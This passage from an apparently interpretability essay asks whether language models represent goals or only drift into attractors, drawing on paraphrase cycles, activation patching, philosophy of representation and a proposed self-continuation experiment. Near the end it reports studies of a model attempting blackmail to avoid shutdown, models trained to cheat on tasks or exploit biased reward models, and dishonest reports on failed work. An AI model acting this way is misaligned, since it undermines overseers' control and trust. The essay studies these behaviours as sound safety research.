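Here d is the share of the text that must be edited to turn one version into the other. A τ of 1 means that every version is identical to the one two rounds before. τ was 0.60 for Llama-3 70B, where the cycle was fairly weak, 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A text that stopped changing would also have a τ of 1, so τ doesn't distinguish a cycle from a text that no longer changes. Comparisons between all pairs of rounds do, and they show that the even rounds resemble each other, as do the odd rounds.

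Wang and colleagues then measured how predictable each paraphrase was given the previous one, using perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. This perplexity fell over the rounds to a lower limit. The reverse perplexity, which measures how hard it is for a model to reconstruct the previous text from its paraphrase, began high, dropped quickly and ended level with the forward perplexity. The paraphrases that a model proposed in each round also became less diverse, as measured by the Vendi score, which is 1 when they are all identical. Part of the narrowing comes from the procedure, which generated ten candidates in each round and always kept the most probable.

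These are measurements of texts and output probabilities, so they don't show what the activations contained, but the set-up limits what could carry the cycle from one round to the next. Only the text passes between rounds. The cycle survived even when Wang and colleagues switched between four different models, which can't pass activations to each other. A simple mechanism would be enough to produce the cycle. If a model has two favourite wordings for a sentence and has to change the one in front of it, it will alternate between them. No activation has to represent the alternation, because it results from applying the same tendency repeatedly. Polishing a text and translating it back and forth produced similar cycles, with τ at 0.86 and 0.87.

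### A choice made by the first token

An attractor could still involve an early representation that shapes what follows. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) comes closest to showing one. The study used Qwen2.5-1.5B and 61 prompts that invite false answers, such as "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe," or a question about a physics effect that doesn't exist. The model completed each prompt 20 times at a temperature of 0.7. On 27 prompts, it gave at least two correct and two false completions. Correct and false runs of the same prompt differ only because of random token sampling.

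Akarlar then copied activations from a false run into a correct run of the same prompt, at one layer and one position just after the first new token, and also did the reverse. Each combination of layer and direction had 24 trials. At the best layer for each direction, patching turned 87.5% of correct runs false but only 33.3% of false runs correct. Averaged over all 28 layers, the rates were 68.5% and 16.0%. Patching four steps in a row instead of one raised the correction rate from 3 of 24 runs to 8 of 24. Akarlar concludes that false answers form a basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

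The asymmetry is probably real, but the peak figures are unreliable. The patch that produced the 87.5% figure, at layer 20 and the first step, turned only 58.3% of runs false in a repeat in another experiment. Patching in the correcting direction at the same layer and step gave 20.8%, 29.2% and 12.5% in three experiments.

A bigger problem is that Akarlar compares both directions with a baseline of 10.4%, which is how often the model gave a correct answer when it simply started again. That baseline suits corrections, but corruptions should be compared with how often the model gives a false answer without an inserted false activation, which is much higher. The study's counts for the 27 prompts add up to 55% false and 32% correct completions, with the rest unclassified. A patch that only disrupted the run and returned it to its usual odds would therefore produce many more false answers than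 correct ones. The two-state chain has the same asymmetry, since random disturbances would leave it in B most of the time. To rule this out, the study would have needed to insert an unrelated activation into correct runs. Its controls, which use activations from other prompts and from other false runs, cover only the correcting direction.

No probe can tell whether a given run will be correct or false before the texts diverge. Up to the end of the prompt, both kinds of run have the same input and therefore identical activations, and the random draw that separates them hasn't happened yet. The difference between their output distributions is zero at the end of the prompt and jumps after the first token in nearly every case.

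The activations contain some information about how often the model will answer a prompt falsely. A linear probe on the prompt's last token predicted this rate with a correlation of 0.78 across the 61 prompts. But the probe seems to do this by recognising the type of prompt. The model usually gives false answers to questions about invented things and rarely to simple arithmetic, so a probe that can tell these types apart will predict the rate quite well. Within the three largest types, the correlations were −0.05, −0.20 and 0.45, none statistically significant.

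Given the prompt "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", one run begins with "Naypyidaw" and another with "Yangon". After the first token, the activations of the two runs differ, and changing them changes the ending. The activations in the second run carry information about "Yangon", and the rest of the sentence follows from it, but it would be odd to credit the network with the goal of naming the wrong city. To the extent that the patching results hold up, this is an attractor with an early, causally active representation and no goal, which contradicts the assumption that an attractor meets none of the three conditions. However, the activations encode the branch that the text has already taken, so the representation appears before the end of the completion but after the choice of city.

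Akarlar also reports a failed attempt to prevent false answers by removing a single direction from the activations. The direction identified false runs with about 80% accuracy, but when the study removed it during generation, the signal returned within two or three steps. Akarlar attributes this to the shape of the basin. A simpler explanation is that the network recomputes the signal from the tokens already in the text.

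### How firm the basins are

If the text regenerates the activations, the strength of an attractor should depend on how much text the loop keeps. That would explain why Kaplanski's runs left their original cluster more often when the loop kept its full history. When the loop kept only recent text, the inserted text soon dropped out and could no longer keep the run away from that cluster.

The size of the effect also depends on what counts as leaving a basin. About 40 tokens of well-chosen foreign text were enough to make half of the runs end in a different cluster from an undisturbed twin. But undisturbed twins already end in different clusters about 35% of the time, and the insertion never raised that rate by more than about 32 percentage points. Under a stricter measure, a run counts only if it ends still in the cluster that the insertion pushed it into. With the short memory, only about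 16% of runs met this standard for insertions of any length up to 400 tokens. With the full history, about half met it at 1,500 tokens (interval 41 to 61%).

At 2,000 tokens the strict measure fell back to 32%, which suggested that a stronger push was less effective. Kaplanski doubted that this dip was a property of the basins and ran the loops for another 50 steps. The dip shrank by 73%, and the remainder was compatible with zero. Much of the apparent structure came from the choice of when to stop and when to record the cluster. In loops where each output replaces the previous text, nearly every insertion seemed to succeed, but only because the inserted text became the new state. When the model saw the insertion but the loop didn't store it, the success rate fell to between 12 and 32%.

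Small changes inside the network can also affect the later text. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, added tiny random vectors to a model's input embeddings and followed its hidden states through long chains of reasoning. Neighbouring paths of hidden states separated in sudden jumps, but all stayed within a bounded region. An edit to an early activation can therefore change much of the later text even if the edit is unrelated to any later state. If a patch changes the course of a conversation, an experimenter has to show that the new course is the one the patch encodes.

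### Conversations between copies

This inquiry began with the question of what happens inside a model when it talks to a copy of itself. Nobody appears to have published a study that records a model's activations while two copies talk and reach a state like spiritual bliss.

The existing work describes the transcripts. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) used a judge model to sort the stages of each dialogue into six phases, the last two of which correspond to spiritual bliss. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B all reached those two phases within the first half of the dialogue and stayed there, so the state is not peculiar to Claude. Like Ko and Geiping, the paper plots trajectories through a "representation space", but in both cases a separate sentence-embedding model computes the points from the finished text, not from the activations of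 the speaking models.

In Ko and Geiping's debates between different models, GPT-4.1 nano ended on average about two thirds of the way from its own usual endpoint toward its partner's, and Claude Haiku only about a quarter of the way. The endpoint depends on the pair, which makes sense if each model responds to the text in front of it, since its partner writes half of that text. But a model with a weak goal could be moved just as easily.

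Two lines of work examine activations in similar situations. Ko and Geiping describe a study by Lu and colleagues that identified an "Assistant Axis", a direction in activation space along which models drift from their usual assistant character during long conversations, especially when the conversation turns to the model itself or the user is vulnerable. *When Models Examine Themselves* (2026) had models examine their own processing at length and found a direction that separates this self-examination from other text. Steering along that direction changed what a model wrote about itself. The paper also reports that a model used the word "loop" more when its activations at successive steps were more similar. The correlation was 0.44, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation.

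Both directions indicate what kind of text the model is producing now. If a conversation moved along the Assistant Axis turn by turn until it was about cosmic unity, its position on the axis would predict that destination better and better, in the same way that being in B predicts being in B ten steps later.

### Which traces pass for a target

The cases in this section leave four kinds of trace, and they fare differently when someone probes or edits the activations.

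| Trace | Where it appears | Can a probe predict the later state? | Does an edit change the arrival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency in the weights | The two-state chain; probably the paraphrase cycle | Not from the tendency itself | There is no activation to edit |
| Record of the past | Copying heads in a repetition loop; "Yangon" after the first token | Yes, if the past largely fixes what follows | Yes, if the text doesn't restore the record |
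| Label of the current regime | Repetition features; the loop classifiers; perhaps the Assistant Axis | Yes, if the regime lasts | Plausibly; steering self-examination does change the output |
| Forecast of the loop | No clear case so far | Yes, even before the regime begins | Yes, if the network uses the forecast |

A tendency in the weights is the only kind of attractor that fits the proposal's assumption, because the activations beforehand contain nothing about the destination. (Some attractor networks store the patterns they settle into in their connections, which raises the question of what counts as representing them.) Even here, steering can mislead an experimenter. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) uses a steering vector as an adjustable parameter. Adding a small constant vector at every token slightly changes the rule the model follows, and the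 process can settle into a different pattern at each setting. The change can be as simple as raising a single neuron's activation. So if steering at every token sends a conversation to a new destination, the vector needn't encode that destination, because it may only have changed the rule. An edit at a single position, like the one at the newline in the couplets, doesn't have this problem.

Here, as in the couplets, a record of earlier text can be mistaken for a plan, and the solution is again to edit somewhere other than the cue.

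The label of the current regime is harder to rule out. It can pass the probe because a regime that lasts will also be the later regime. Editing the label may well change both the arrival and the words before it, because a model that treats the text as a spiritual exchange will choose every word to suit. That would look like the backward half of the use condition, but the words suit the current regime whether or not they help bring about a later state. Timing can distinguish the label from a represented future state, because the label shouldn't be active before its regime begins. This works only if the experimenter can tell when the regime begins, and Duan and colleagues' loops show how easy it is to place that point too late.

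A forecast of the loop would pass every check on encoding and use, but it could still involve no preference for the loop, as the calculation with the weights showed. The test would therefore misclassify a label as a target if the experimenter gets the start of the regime wrong, and it would always misclassify a forecast as a target unless it includes a separate measure of preference.

The two-state chain suggests how to tell a label from a forecast. When we raised the chance of leaving B from 0.02 to 0.5, nothing changed in A, so a label meaning "the process is now in A" would stay the same. A forecast, made in A, of being in B ten steps later would have to fall from 0.60 to 0.17.

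## Whether reaching a state requires representing it

The two-state chain usually ends up in B, although nothing in A stands for B. Whether that rules out a goal depends on what counts as representing a state and whether a goal needs a representation. Philosophers of cognitive science debated both questions in the 1980s and 1990s, and one of their main examples was a steam engine.

### The centrifugal governor

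James Watt wanted an engine's flywheel to turn at a steady speed even when the steam pressure or the load changed. He connected the flywheel to a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each ending in a metal ball. When the flywheel speeds up, the spindle turns faster and the balls swing outward and upward. As the arms rise, a linkage partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

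In 1995, the philosopher Tim van Gelder used this device, the centrifugal governor, to argue that a system can control something without representing it. He contrasted it with an imaginary computational governor, which measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates how far to move the valve, moves it and starts again. That machine needs a symbol for each quantity it handles. He argued that in Watt's governor, not even the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. He pointed out that standard explanations of the device never mention representations. Correlation alone would not make the angle represent the speed, and even the correlation is poor, because the arms lag behind the flywheel whenever the speed is changing. His main reason was that the angle and the speed continuously determine each other, which he considered too subtle a relationship for the concept of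 representation to describe.

Bechtel's *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* answers each of these arguments. He holds that something represents the speed if it carries information about the speed and another process, its user, uses it because of that information. He agrees that correlation alone is not enough, but here the valve is the user. Watt added the arms because the valve can't respond to the flywheel's speed directly, and the arms turn that speed into an angle that the valve can respond to. When the arms lag, they briefly misrepresent the speed, but anything that can represent can also misrepresent. The arms can also represent the speed while the two influence each other, because a representation can help change what it represents.

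Bechtel's account is close to the encoding and use conditions. The arm angle carries information about the speed, and anyone who lifted the arms by hand would slow the engine. Tonneau suggests that van Gelder and Bechtel disagree because they have different conceptions of representation. That seems right, since they agree about how every part of the machine moves.

### What stands for the desired speed

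This dispute is about the engine's current speed. The proposed test instead looks for a representation of the state a system is heading for, which for the governor is the speed at which the engine settles.

The arms can't represent that speed, because their angle follows the actual speed, whatever it is. At a steady speed, the angle θ between the arms and the spindle satisfies

cos θ = g / (LΩ²)

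where g is the acceleration due to gravity, L is the length of the arms and Ω is the speed of the spindle in radians per second. With arms half a metre long, an angle of 45 degrees corresponds to about 50 turns a minute and an angle of 30 degrees to about 45. Suppose the engine has to do heavier work. It needs more steam, so the valve has to stay further open, which means that the arms have to hang lower and the engine settles at a lower speed. A simple governor therefore doesn't hold one fixed speed. It settles wherever the steam it lets through balances the load.

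The best candidate for a represented target is the rod that links the arms to the valve. Its length determines how far open the valve is at each arm angle, so changing it makes the engine settle at a different speed. The rod resembles the vase-moving robot's memory registers, where a small change also produces a new destination. But nothing in the machine compares the rod's length with the current speed, and the same length gives different speeds under different loads.

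Whether the rod represents the desired speed depends on the account of representation. Bechtel quotes a definition by the computer scientist Allen Newell, on which X designates Y for a process if the process takes X as input and its behaviour then depends on Y. The rod is part of the process, not an input to it, so by this definition it probably designates nothing. Bechtel himself emphasizes function most, meaning what a thing is there to do. If a mechanic cut the rod to a particular length to get a certain speed, one could say its length represents that speed. By contrast, the computational governor contains an explicit value for the desired speed on any of these accounts.

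The computational governor also shows that an attractor system can represent its end state. If the governor works properly, the engine returns to the desired speed from many starting speeds, so that speed is an attractor. The same state can therefore be both a represented target and an attractor, because steering toward a represented target is one way of producing an attractor.

### A pattern stored in the weights

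In a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory named after the physicist John Hopfield, the end state is in the machinery and not in the current activity. The network consists of units that each have the value 1 or −1, and a weight connects every pair of units. To store a pattern p, we set the weight between units i and j to the product of their values in the pattern:

w(i,j) = p(i) · p(j), and w(i,i) = 0

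For four units and the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1), the weights are:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unit 1** | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| **Unit 2** | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Unit 3** | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Unit 4** | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

To update a unit, we multiply the value of each other unit by its weight, add up the products, and set the unit to 1 if the sum is positive and to −1 if it is negative. Now flip the first unit, so that the network is in the state (−1, −1, 1, −1). The sum for the first unit is

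(−1)(−1) + (1)(1) + (−1)(−1) = 3

so the unit changes back to 1 and the network is in the stored pattern again. The sums for the other three units are −1, 1 and −1, which match their current values, so they stay as they are whichever unit we update first.

The activations before the update don't contain the end state. A second network that stores the pattern (−1, −1, 1, −1) could have the same activations, and it would not change. Since the same activations lead to different end states in the two networks, the difference must come from the weights. The sum of 3 indicates the coming change, but it appears only during the update and concerns only one unit.

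A probe could still predict the end state. The same weights make the mirror image (−1, 1, −1, 1) an attractor too. Of the 16 possible states, five always end in the stored pattern and five always end in its mirror image. The other six can end in either, depending on which unit we update first. The quantity s₁ − s₂ + s₃ − s₄, where s₁ to s₄ are the current values of the units, is positive for the first five states, negative for the next five and zero for the other six. A linear probe that learned to compute it would correctly predict the end state whenever the starting state determines it. But the probe's coefficients, 1, −1, 1 and −1, are the stored pattern, so training would have put into the probe what the network holds in its weights.

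There are reasons to say that the Hopfield weights represent the pattern. Bechtel notes that researchers have described both the weights and the activation patterns of neural networks as representations, with the weights as latent knowledge and the activations as what is currently going on. Even van Gelder, in a passage written with Robert Port that Bechtel quotes, allows that attractors and parameter settings can have representational status. The weights' function is another reason to count them, because we chose them to store this pattern, whereas nobody shaped a valley to determine where a ball comes to rest.

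The functional account gives a less clear answer for a language model. Pretraining adjusts the weights to predict text, and Anthropic reported that the spiritual bliss state emerged without intentional training for it. If the state is a by-product, the weights may reliably lead to it without having that function.

Whether or not a Hopfield network's weights encode its stored patterns, the proposed test can't treat a state as encoded just because the weights make the network tend to reach it. The weights and the text so far determine all of a network's output probabilities, so by that standard every network would encode every state it tends to reach, and the encoding condition couldn't distinguish goals from attractors. The test therefore has to require a representation in the activations, which means it will miss any goal that a network stores the way a Hopfield network stores its patterns.

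### The queen that comes out early

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives an example of what such a goal could look like. In a review of Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (1998), Dennett recalls the designer of a chess program criticising a rival program by saying that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful, because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. But Dennett says that none of the rival program's many explicit representations meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

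Dennett doesn't explain why the program behaved this way, but a simple scoring rule could produce the habit. Suppose that a program gives higher scores to positions in which its pieces can reach more squares. After each side has moved its king's pawn two squares, White's queen can reach 4 squares. On h5, it could reach 13. Moving a knight from g1 to f3, its usual first move, increases the number of squares it can reach only from 3 to 5. The program will therefore tend to bring out the queen, even though its rule treats all pieces alike.

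Such a program may well look a few moves ahead and so represent a future position with its queen on h5, along with many positions it will never reach. Its preference lies in the rule that scores these positions, and none of the representations is itself the goal. The weight w(s) was separate from the forecast p(s|c) in much the same way in the earlier calculation.

Fodor took up this kind of objection in *Psychosemantics* (1987). He points out that the program has more than a disposition to believe that it should get its queen out, because it actually operates on the belief. The standard reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, distinguishes a program's rules from the data they manipulate. Some rules must be built in, since no computer can represent all its rules explicitly, but the data must be explicit because the rules can't operate on something that isn't there.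 On Fodor's view, a reasoner must explicitly represent the content of any belief or desire that is an actual episode in their reasoning and plays a causal role in it. So a program can follow a rule that brings the queen out early without representing the rule.

The reply protects Fodor's theory, but describing the program's behaviour as a goal is still just as useful. An opponent who expects the queen early will do well against the program whether the tendency is stored explicitly or follows from the scoring rule. But if "get the queen out early" were an explicit piece of data, the program could combine it with other data and, for instance, drop it against an opponent who is good at trapping queens. A tendency that follows from the scoring rule will persist against such an opponent unless the program's search happens to find the trap.

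So failing to find a represented target doesn't show that there is no goal. Transcoders may lack features for a state that a network represents. But even if researchers could read every activation perfectly, they could list every explicit representation in Dennett's chess program and find no goal concerning the queen, though the program would still bring its queen out.

Language models could have a goal of this kind too. If a character ends nearly every reply with a question, a reader may predict its behaviour well by assuming it wants company, even if the network only makes questions more likely after almost any text.

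### Two definitions

Whether the chess program or the questioning character has a goal depends on the definition, and definitions of goals easily become circular. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness*, a survey for AI safety researchers, notes that goals are what goal-directed systems push towards, which doesn't help until we know which systems are goal-directed. A definition can avoid this circularity by requiring the system to represent a future state, or by considering only which states it moves towards.

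The animal behaviour researcher David McFarland distinguished three kinds of system. A goal-achieving system recognises its goal on arrival, or at least changes its behaviour there, but the environment largely determines how it gets there. An example would be a robot vacuum cleaner that bumps around a room at random and stops when it touches its charging dock. A goal-seeking system moves toward an end state that it doesn't explicitly represent. McFarland's example is a marble that always comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl. A goal-directed system contains an explicit representation of its goal that guides its behaviour.

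On these definitions, Watt's governor is goal-seeking, unless we count the rod's length as a representation of the desired speed. Bechtel's argument that the arms represent the current speed doesn't change this, since they still don't represent the desired speed. The computational governor is goal-directed. The chess program is goal-seeking with respect to the queen, even if it explicitly represents other goals, such as checkmate.

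In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines optimizing systems without requiring them to represent their targets. They only have to reach a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger basin and recover from disturbances. In the Hopfield network, the stored pattern is a target configuration. Its basin contains at least the five states that always lead there, and the network recovers when its first unit is flipped. All three of McFarland's classes can meet this definition. Even the vacuum cleaner does if it reliably finds its dock from anywhere in the room and finds it again after someone carries it away.

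Flint's definition is broad, which is its main weakness as a definition of a goal. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs with a pendulum returning to rest. Only the woodpecker is goal-directed in the ordinary sense, but an account based on a tendency to reach or maintain some state has trouble excluding the pendulum. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem and tries to explain the difference by appealing to value rather than representation. Flint isn't trying to exclude cases like the pendulum.

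Barandiaran and Rama's account, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, falls between McFarland's and Flint's. It describes goals as transient attractors, which shape an organism's movements only for a time. It also requires that the organism start an action in relation to the goal, and that it compensate for disturbances or switch to another strategy. A ball rolling into a valley fails these requirements because the valley's pull is permanent and the ball doesn't start the movement itself. A person reaching for a cup meets them, and the account doesn't require an explicit inner picture of the cup in hand.

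Other researchers think that representing the state is central, at least in people. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) argues that we mostly choose actions because they are likely to bring about a state we currently have as a goal. In model-based reinforcement learning, by contrast, a system predicts the outcomes of possible actions and then chooses among them. The paper considers this subtly backward as a description of most human behaviour, because the goal should come before the prediction. Both kinds of system represent future states, though, so finding such a representation in a network would not show which kind it is.

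### What a result would mean

The proposed test is for McFarland's last category. It assumes that a goal is an explicit representation that guides behaviour, that this representation is in the activations and not the weights, and that researchers would recognise it if they saw it. Proponents of each position above would interpret the result differently.

Suppose researchers find a represented future state, show that editing it redirects the text, and have evidence of a preference for it. The process would then be goal-directed under McFarland's definition, and Bechtel should accept the finding as a representation because later computations use it. Van Gelder would accept it only if calling the activations a representation helped explain the text, and he would have little reason to do so if a description of the text's general tendencies predicted the effects of the edits just as well. Flint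 would consider the process an optimizing system even without the represented state, but the finding would explain how the process reaches its target.

They would disagree more about a negative result. If the search was thorough, Fodor's view would imply that no desire for the state occurred as an episode in the network's computation, though the network could still follow an implicit rule that favours the state. Flint's definition depends only on behaviour, so the result would change nothing. Dennett's example suggests that he would keep talking of a goal as long as doing so predicts the text. *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* (Dennett, 1988) opens with the philosopher W. V. Quine's view that talk of beliefs and desires is practically indispensable in daily life but an "essentially dramatic idiom", a description that is almost literally true when the talk is about a character in generated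 text.

The same weights compute a talkative character and a taciturn one, so the weights alone cannot explain why the two differ. The difference must come from the text and reach the output through the activations. A goal that only one of the characters has must therefore leave some trace in the activations, but that trace need not represent a future state. The activations could contain only a label such as "lonely speaker", while the weights contain the tendency for lonely speakers to ask more questions. This resembles the Hopfield network, where the current state determines which of two stored patterns the network will reach and the weights determine what those patterns are. If an experimenter replaced the label with "taciturn speaker", the character would ask fewer questions and the conversation would probably end sooner, although neither label represents how long the conversation will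 last.

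## Testing for a character's own continuation

In the carrot couplet, the planned word was seven tokens away, and the verse form called for a rhyme. A character's continued presence is a state of a whole conversation. If replies are 200 tokens long, the tenth reply from now is about 2,000 tokens away, and no verse form or grammar requires the character to still be speaking then.

The evidence for planning weakens long before that distance. On ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes already failed at eight tokens. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained a separate nonlinear probe for each distance on their artificial grammar, and found the results inconclusive about long-range planning. Dong and colleagues probed furthest ahead, to the end of a reply. But when they applied their probes during the reply, accuracy fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model makes a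 plan, then writes locally, then returns to the plan. However, they had trained the probes on activations from the prompt, so the dip may only mean that the model encodes the same information differently later.

A short search found no published experiment that applies all three conditions to a character's own continuation. The closest studies cover parts of such an experiment.

### What could carry a target across turns

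If a character's first reply already serves a target ten replies away, one possible explanation is that the network recomputes the target at every token from its weights and the text so far. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, describes a likely case in a model trained to please biased reward models, the systems that score its answers. At the start of its replies, the model's activations pointed to the words "reward" and "bias", even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". Nothing in that question suggests either word, so they must come from the weights.

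The network could also form the target once and fetch it later through attention, as it does with the newline in the couplets. In the same study, the researchers added a direction for "lightning" to the activations in the user's turn and told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have planted a thought. The model named lightning only when it reached the point in its reply where it reported the thought. Planted concepts appeared in its reports at a rate of 0.54, which fell to 0.09 when the researchers disabled the 1% of attention heads best suited to relaying such directions. Disabling random heads did not lower it. An activation can therefore remain available across a turn boundary until the model uses it, at least within one exchange.

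The third carrier is the text. A character who writes "I'll tell you the rest tomorrow" has left a reason to continue that any later reader can act on, including a different model. Written text can replace activations in other tasks too. When the researchers removed much of the content that their method can read in Sonnet 4.5's activations, the model's answers to maths problems worsened much less if it wrote out the steps than if it answered directly.

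The carrier affects what an experiment can find. If the network recomputes the target at each token, a single edit will fade, much as the direction Akarlar removed came back within two or three steps. If the text carries the target, the activations may contain nothing unusual after the first reply.

### A goal on a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for a plan that spans many actions. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a map made of text characters and had it choose one move at a time. The prompt stated the goal of reaching the square marked G in as few steps as possible.

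Nonlinear probes on the activations identified about 70% of the map's squares correctly, compared with 39% for linear ones. The probes' best guesses for the agent's position and the goal were on average less than two squares off, even on the largest maps. Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder to predict the next ten moves at once from the activations. It got the first move right 66% of the time using activations from after the model had reasoned about its move, and 42% using those from before. With the activations from before reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7% of the time, against 0.1% for guessing. The model therefore encodes a rough plan, but the decoder could read little of it beyond a few steps.

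On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map, and 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real map made sense on the decoded one. About 87% of all moves were optimal on the real map, so the decoded map predicts the model's behaviour slightly less well than the real one does. Agreement with the decoded map rises when the researchers allow several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, but extra candidates also make more moves count as optimal.

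Arghal and colleagues also tried activation patching, using pairs of maps with different best moves. Patching a single layer never changed the move in 456 runs. Patching all layers at once did, but only at the map's tokens or at the token just before the move. Neither result is evidence of a plan, because replacing the map's activations in every layer is much like showing the model a different map, and replacing every layer at the token before the move copies the other run's answer. They call these experiments preliminary and leave the causal question open.

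Because the prompt supplies the goal, a probe that locates it may have found only a record of the letter G. A character's tendency to stay in a conversation would often not come from the prompt. One variant of the task is closer to this case. The map contained a key but no door, so the key was useless, yet the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. They measured only the model's moves, which don't show whether it represented the key as a target or moved towards it out of habit.

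### The Jacobian lens

A probe can only find what an experimenter has trained it to find. The method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Jacobian lens, instead ranks every word in the vocabulary by how strongly an activation disposes the model to write it. For each layer l, the researchers compute

J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

Here h(l, t) is the residual stream at layer l and position t, and h(final, t′) is the last layer's vector at position t′. The derivative gives the effect of a small change in the first on the second. The average runs over 1,000 prompts, over all positions t, and over all positions t′ from t onwards, so it covers effects on the present token and on future ones. The lens then reads an activation h as

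lens(h) = softmax( W · norm( J(l) · h ) )

where W is the matrix that turns the last layer's vector into token scores and norm is the network's usual rescaling. Averaging over many prompts removes the way one particular context uses the activation. What remains is a general disposition to write certain words, which is not a forecast that the model will write them.

The lens can find one-word plans. After "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 ended the next line with "coming fight", and "fight" was already in the readout at the start of that line. When the researchers swapped the direction for "fight" with the one for "light", the ending became "morning light".

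They also applied the lens to two models that other researchers had trained to misbehave. One was the model with "reward" and "bias" in its activations. The other had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When a user asked it for an ordinary credit-card number checker, the readout included "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick". The researchers only read the words in these models and did not edit them.

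They edited such words in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. In one staged scenario, an AI assistant with access to a company's email learns that the executive who will shut it down that day is having an affair. When Sonnet 4.5 processed the announcement of the shutdown, the readout filled with "threat", "survival", "shutdown", "self" and "preservation". This is the closest published precedent for a model representing its character's own continuation. But a summary of the announcement would use much the same words, so they could simply label the situation.

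The researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and similar words, which reflect a recognition that the situation is staged, but left "survival" and "preservation" in place. The model then mentioned being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. This shows that recognising a test helps to restrain the model, but not that "survival" or "preservation" drives the blackmail. An experimenter could check that by also removing those directions and counting the attempts again.

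In the Haiku 4.5 experiment, researchers trained the model to write ethical reflections for moments when someone interrupts a task and asks for them. In tests without interruptions, its score for dishonesty in reports on failed work fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the activation directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, such as "ethical" and "truth", raised the score to 0.22. So activations that encode something the model might say can shape its text even if it never says it, which means a represented future need not be a forecast or a target.

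The lens has two limits that matter for self-continuation. It covers only concepts that a single token can name, though some early extensions cover phrases. It could therefore show "survival" but not the idea of a character still being at a desk an hour later. It also misses some of what the network does automatically. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations for a Spanish passage, the model answered questions as if the passage were French, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A habit of prolonging conversations could work the same way, and the lens would then not show it.

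### Matched scenes

An experiment on self-continuation needs scenes that differ only in whether the character continues. Suppose a script has a night porter and a guest talking at a hotel desk at ten o'clock. In one version, the porter's shift ends at eleven and a colleague replaces him. In the other, his shift lasts until six in the morning. The network writes all the lines, each beginning with the speaker's name. At line 30, the program inserts a stage direction that the clock strikes eleven. The relevant future state is whether the porter still has lines after that.

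At ten o'clock both versions are in an ordinary conversation and differ only in what happens later. So, as in the two-state chain, a forecast should already differ between them but a label should not.

The porter's absence also has to be separated from the end of the text, because a network that expects the text to stop will expect no more lines from anyone. This takes four versions. The porter either stays or leaves, and a heading announces either that the play ends at eleven or that it continues. If m is the average activation at a chosen token in each version, the direction for the porter's presence is

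d = ½ [ m(stays, play continues) − m(leaves, play continues) ] + ½ [ m(stays, play ends) − m(leaves, play ends) ]

Each bracket compares two versions in which the text has the same future, so the expectation of the text's end largely cancels out.

The experiment needs a separate control for length, because Dong and colleagues could predict the length of an upcoming reply from the prompt. In *LARFT* (2026), a study of how models follow length instructions, the activation at the first token of a reply can carry a planned length, and the activation at the last token carries a running count of what the model has written. So the porter's replies should match in length and position, and the experimenter should check that d doesn't predict the length of a reply in scenes where nobody leaves.

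The cue is the hardest confound to remove. If d comes only from shifts that end at eleven or at six, it may encode the hour. The scenes should use many reasons for leaving, such as a train, an illness or a dismissal, and the direction should be tested on reasons not used to compute it. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used a similar check in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, a study of which tasks models prefer. In one model, their probe's predictions correlated with the model's preferences at 0.87 on familiar topics and 0.83 on a topic left out of training. The same kind of probe did worse when trained on a separate model that only encodes the text's content. If such a probe could tell the porter scenes apart as well as d does, the direction would probably reflect only the script's content.

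### Edits and measurements

The experimenter edits the residual stream at the first token of one of the porter's replies, several lines after the script mentions the shift and before the clock strikes. The edit adds a multiple of d in scenes where the porter should leave and subtracts it in scenes where he should stay. Random vectors of the same size serve as a baseline. The grid results suggest that editing one layer may not be enough, so it makes sense to try a band of middle layers, still at a single token.

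Three measurements follow.

1. The words of the edited reply, such as questions, offers and reasons for staying on.
2. Whether those words help to bring about the later state.
3. Whether the porter still speaks after eleven.

To measure the effect of the words alone, the experimenter takes the text up to the end of the reply the edited network wrote, removes the edit, and has the network write the rest. If the porter stays more often than he does after a reply written without the edit, those words make his presence more likely even once the edit is gone. This extends the method of Maar and colleagues, who had a model refill the last word of a line.

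The opposite run shows whether stored activations represent the target. The experimenter makes the network reproduce the original reply word for word with the edit in place, and keeps the resulting activations for later tokens to attend to. If the porter then stays more often, the text can't be the reason. If neither run has any effect but editing every token does, the network probably recomputes the state.

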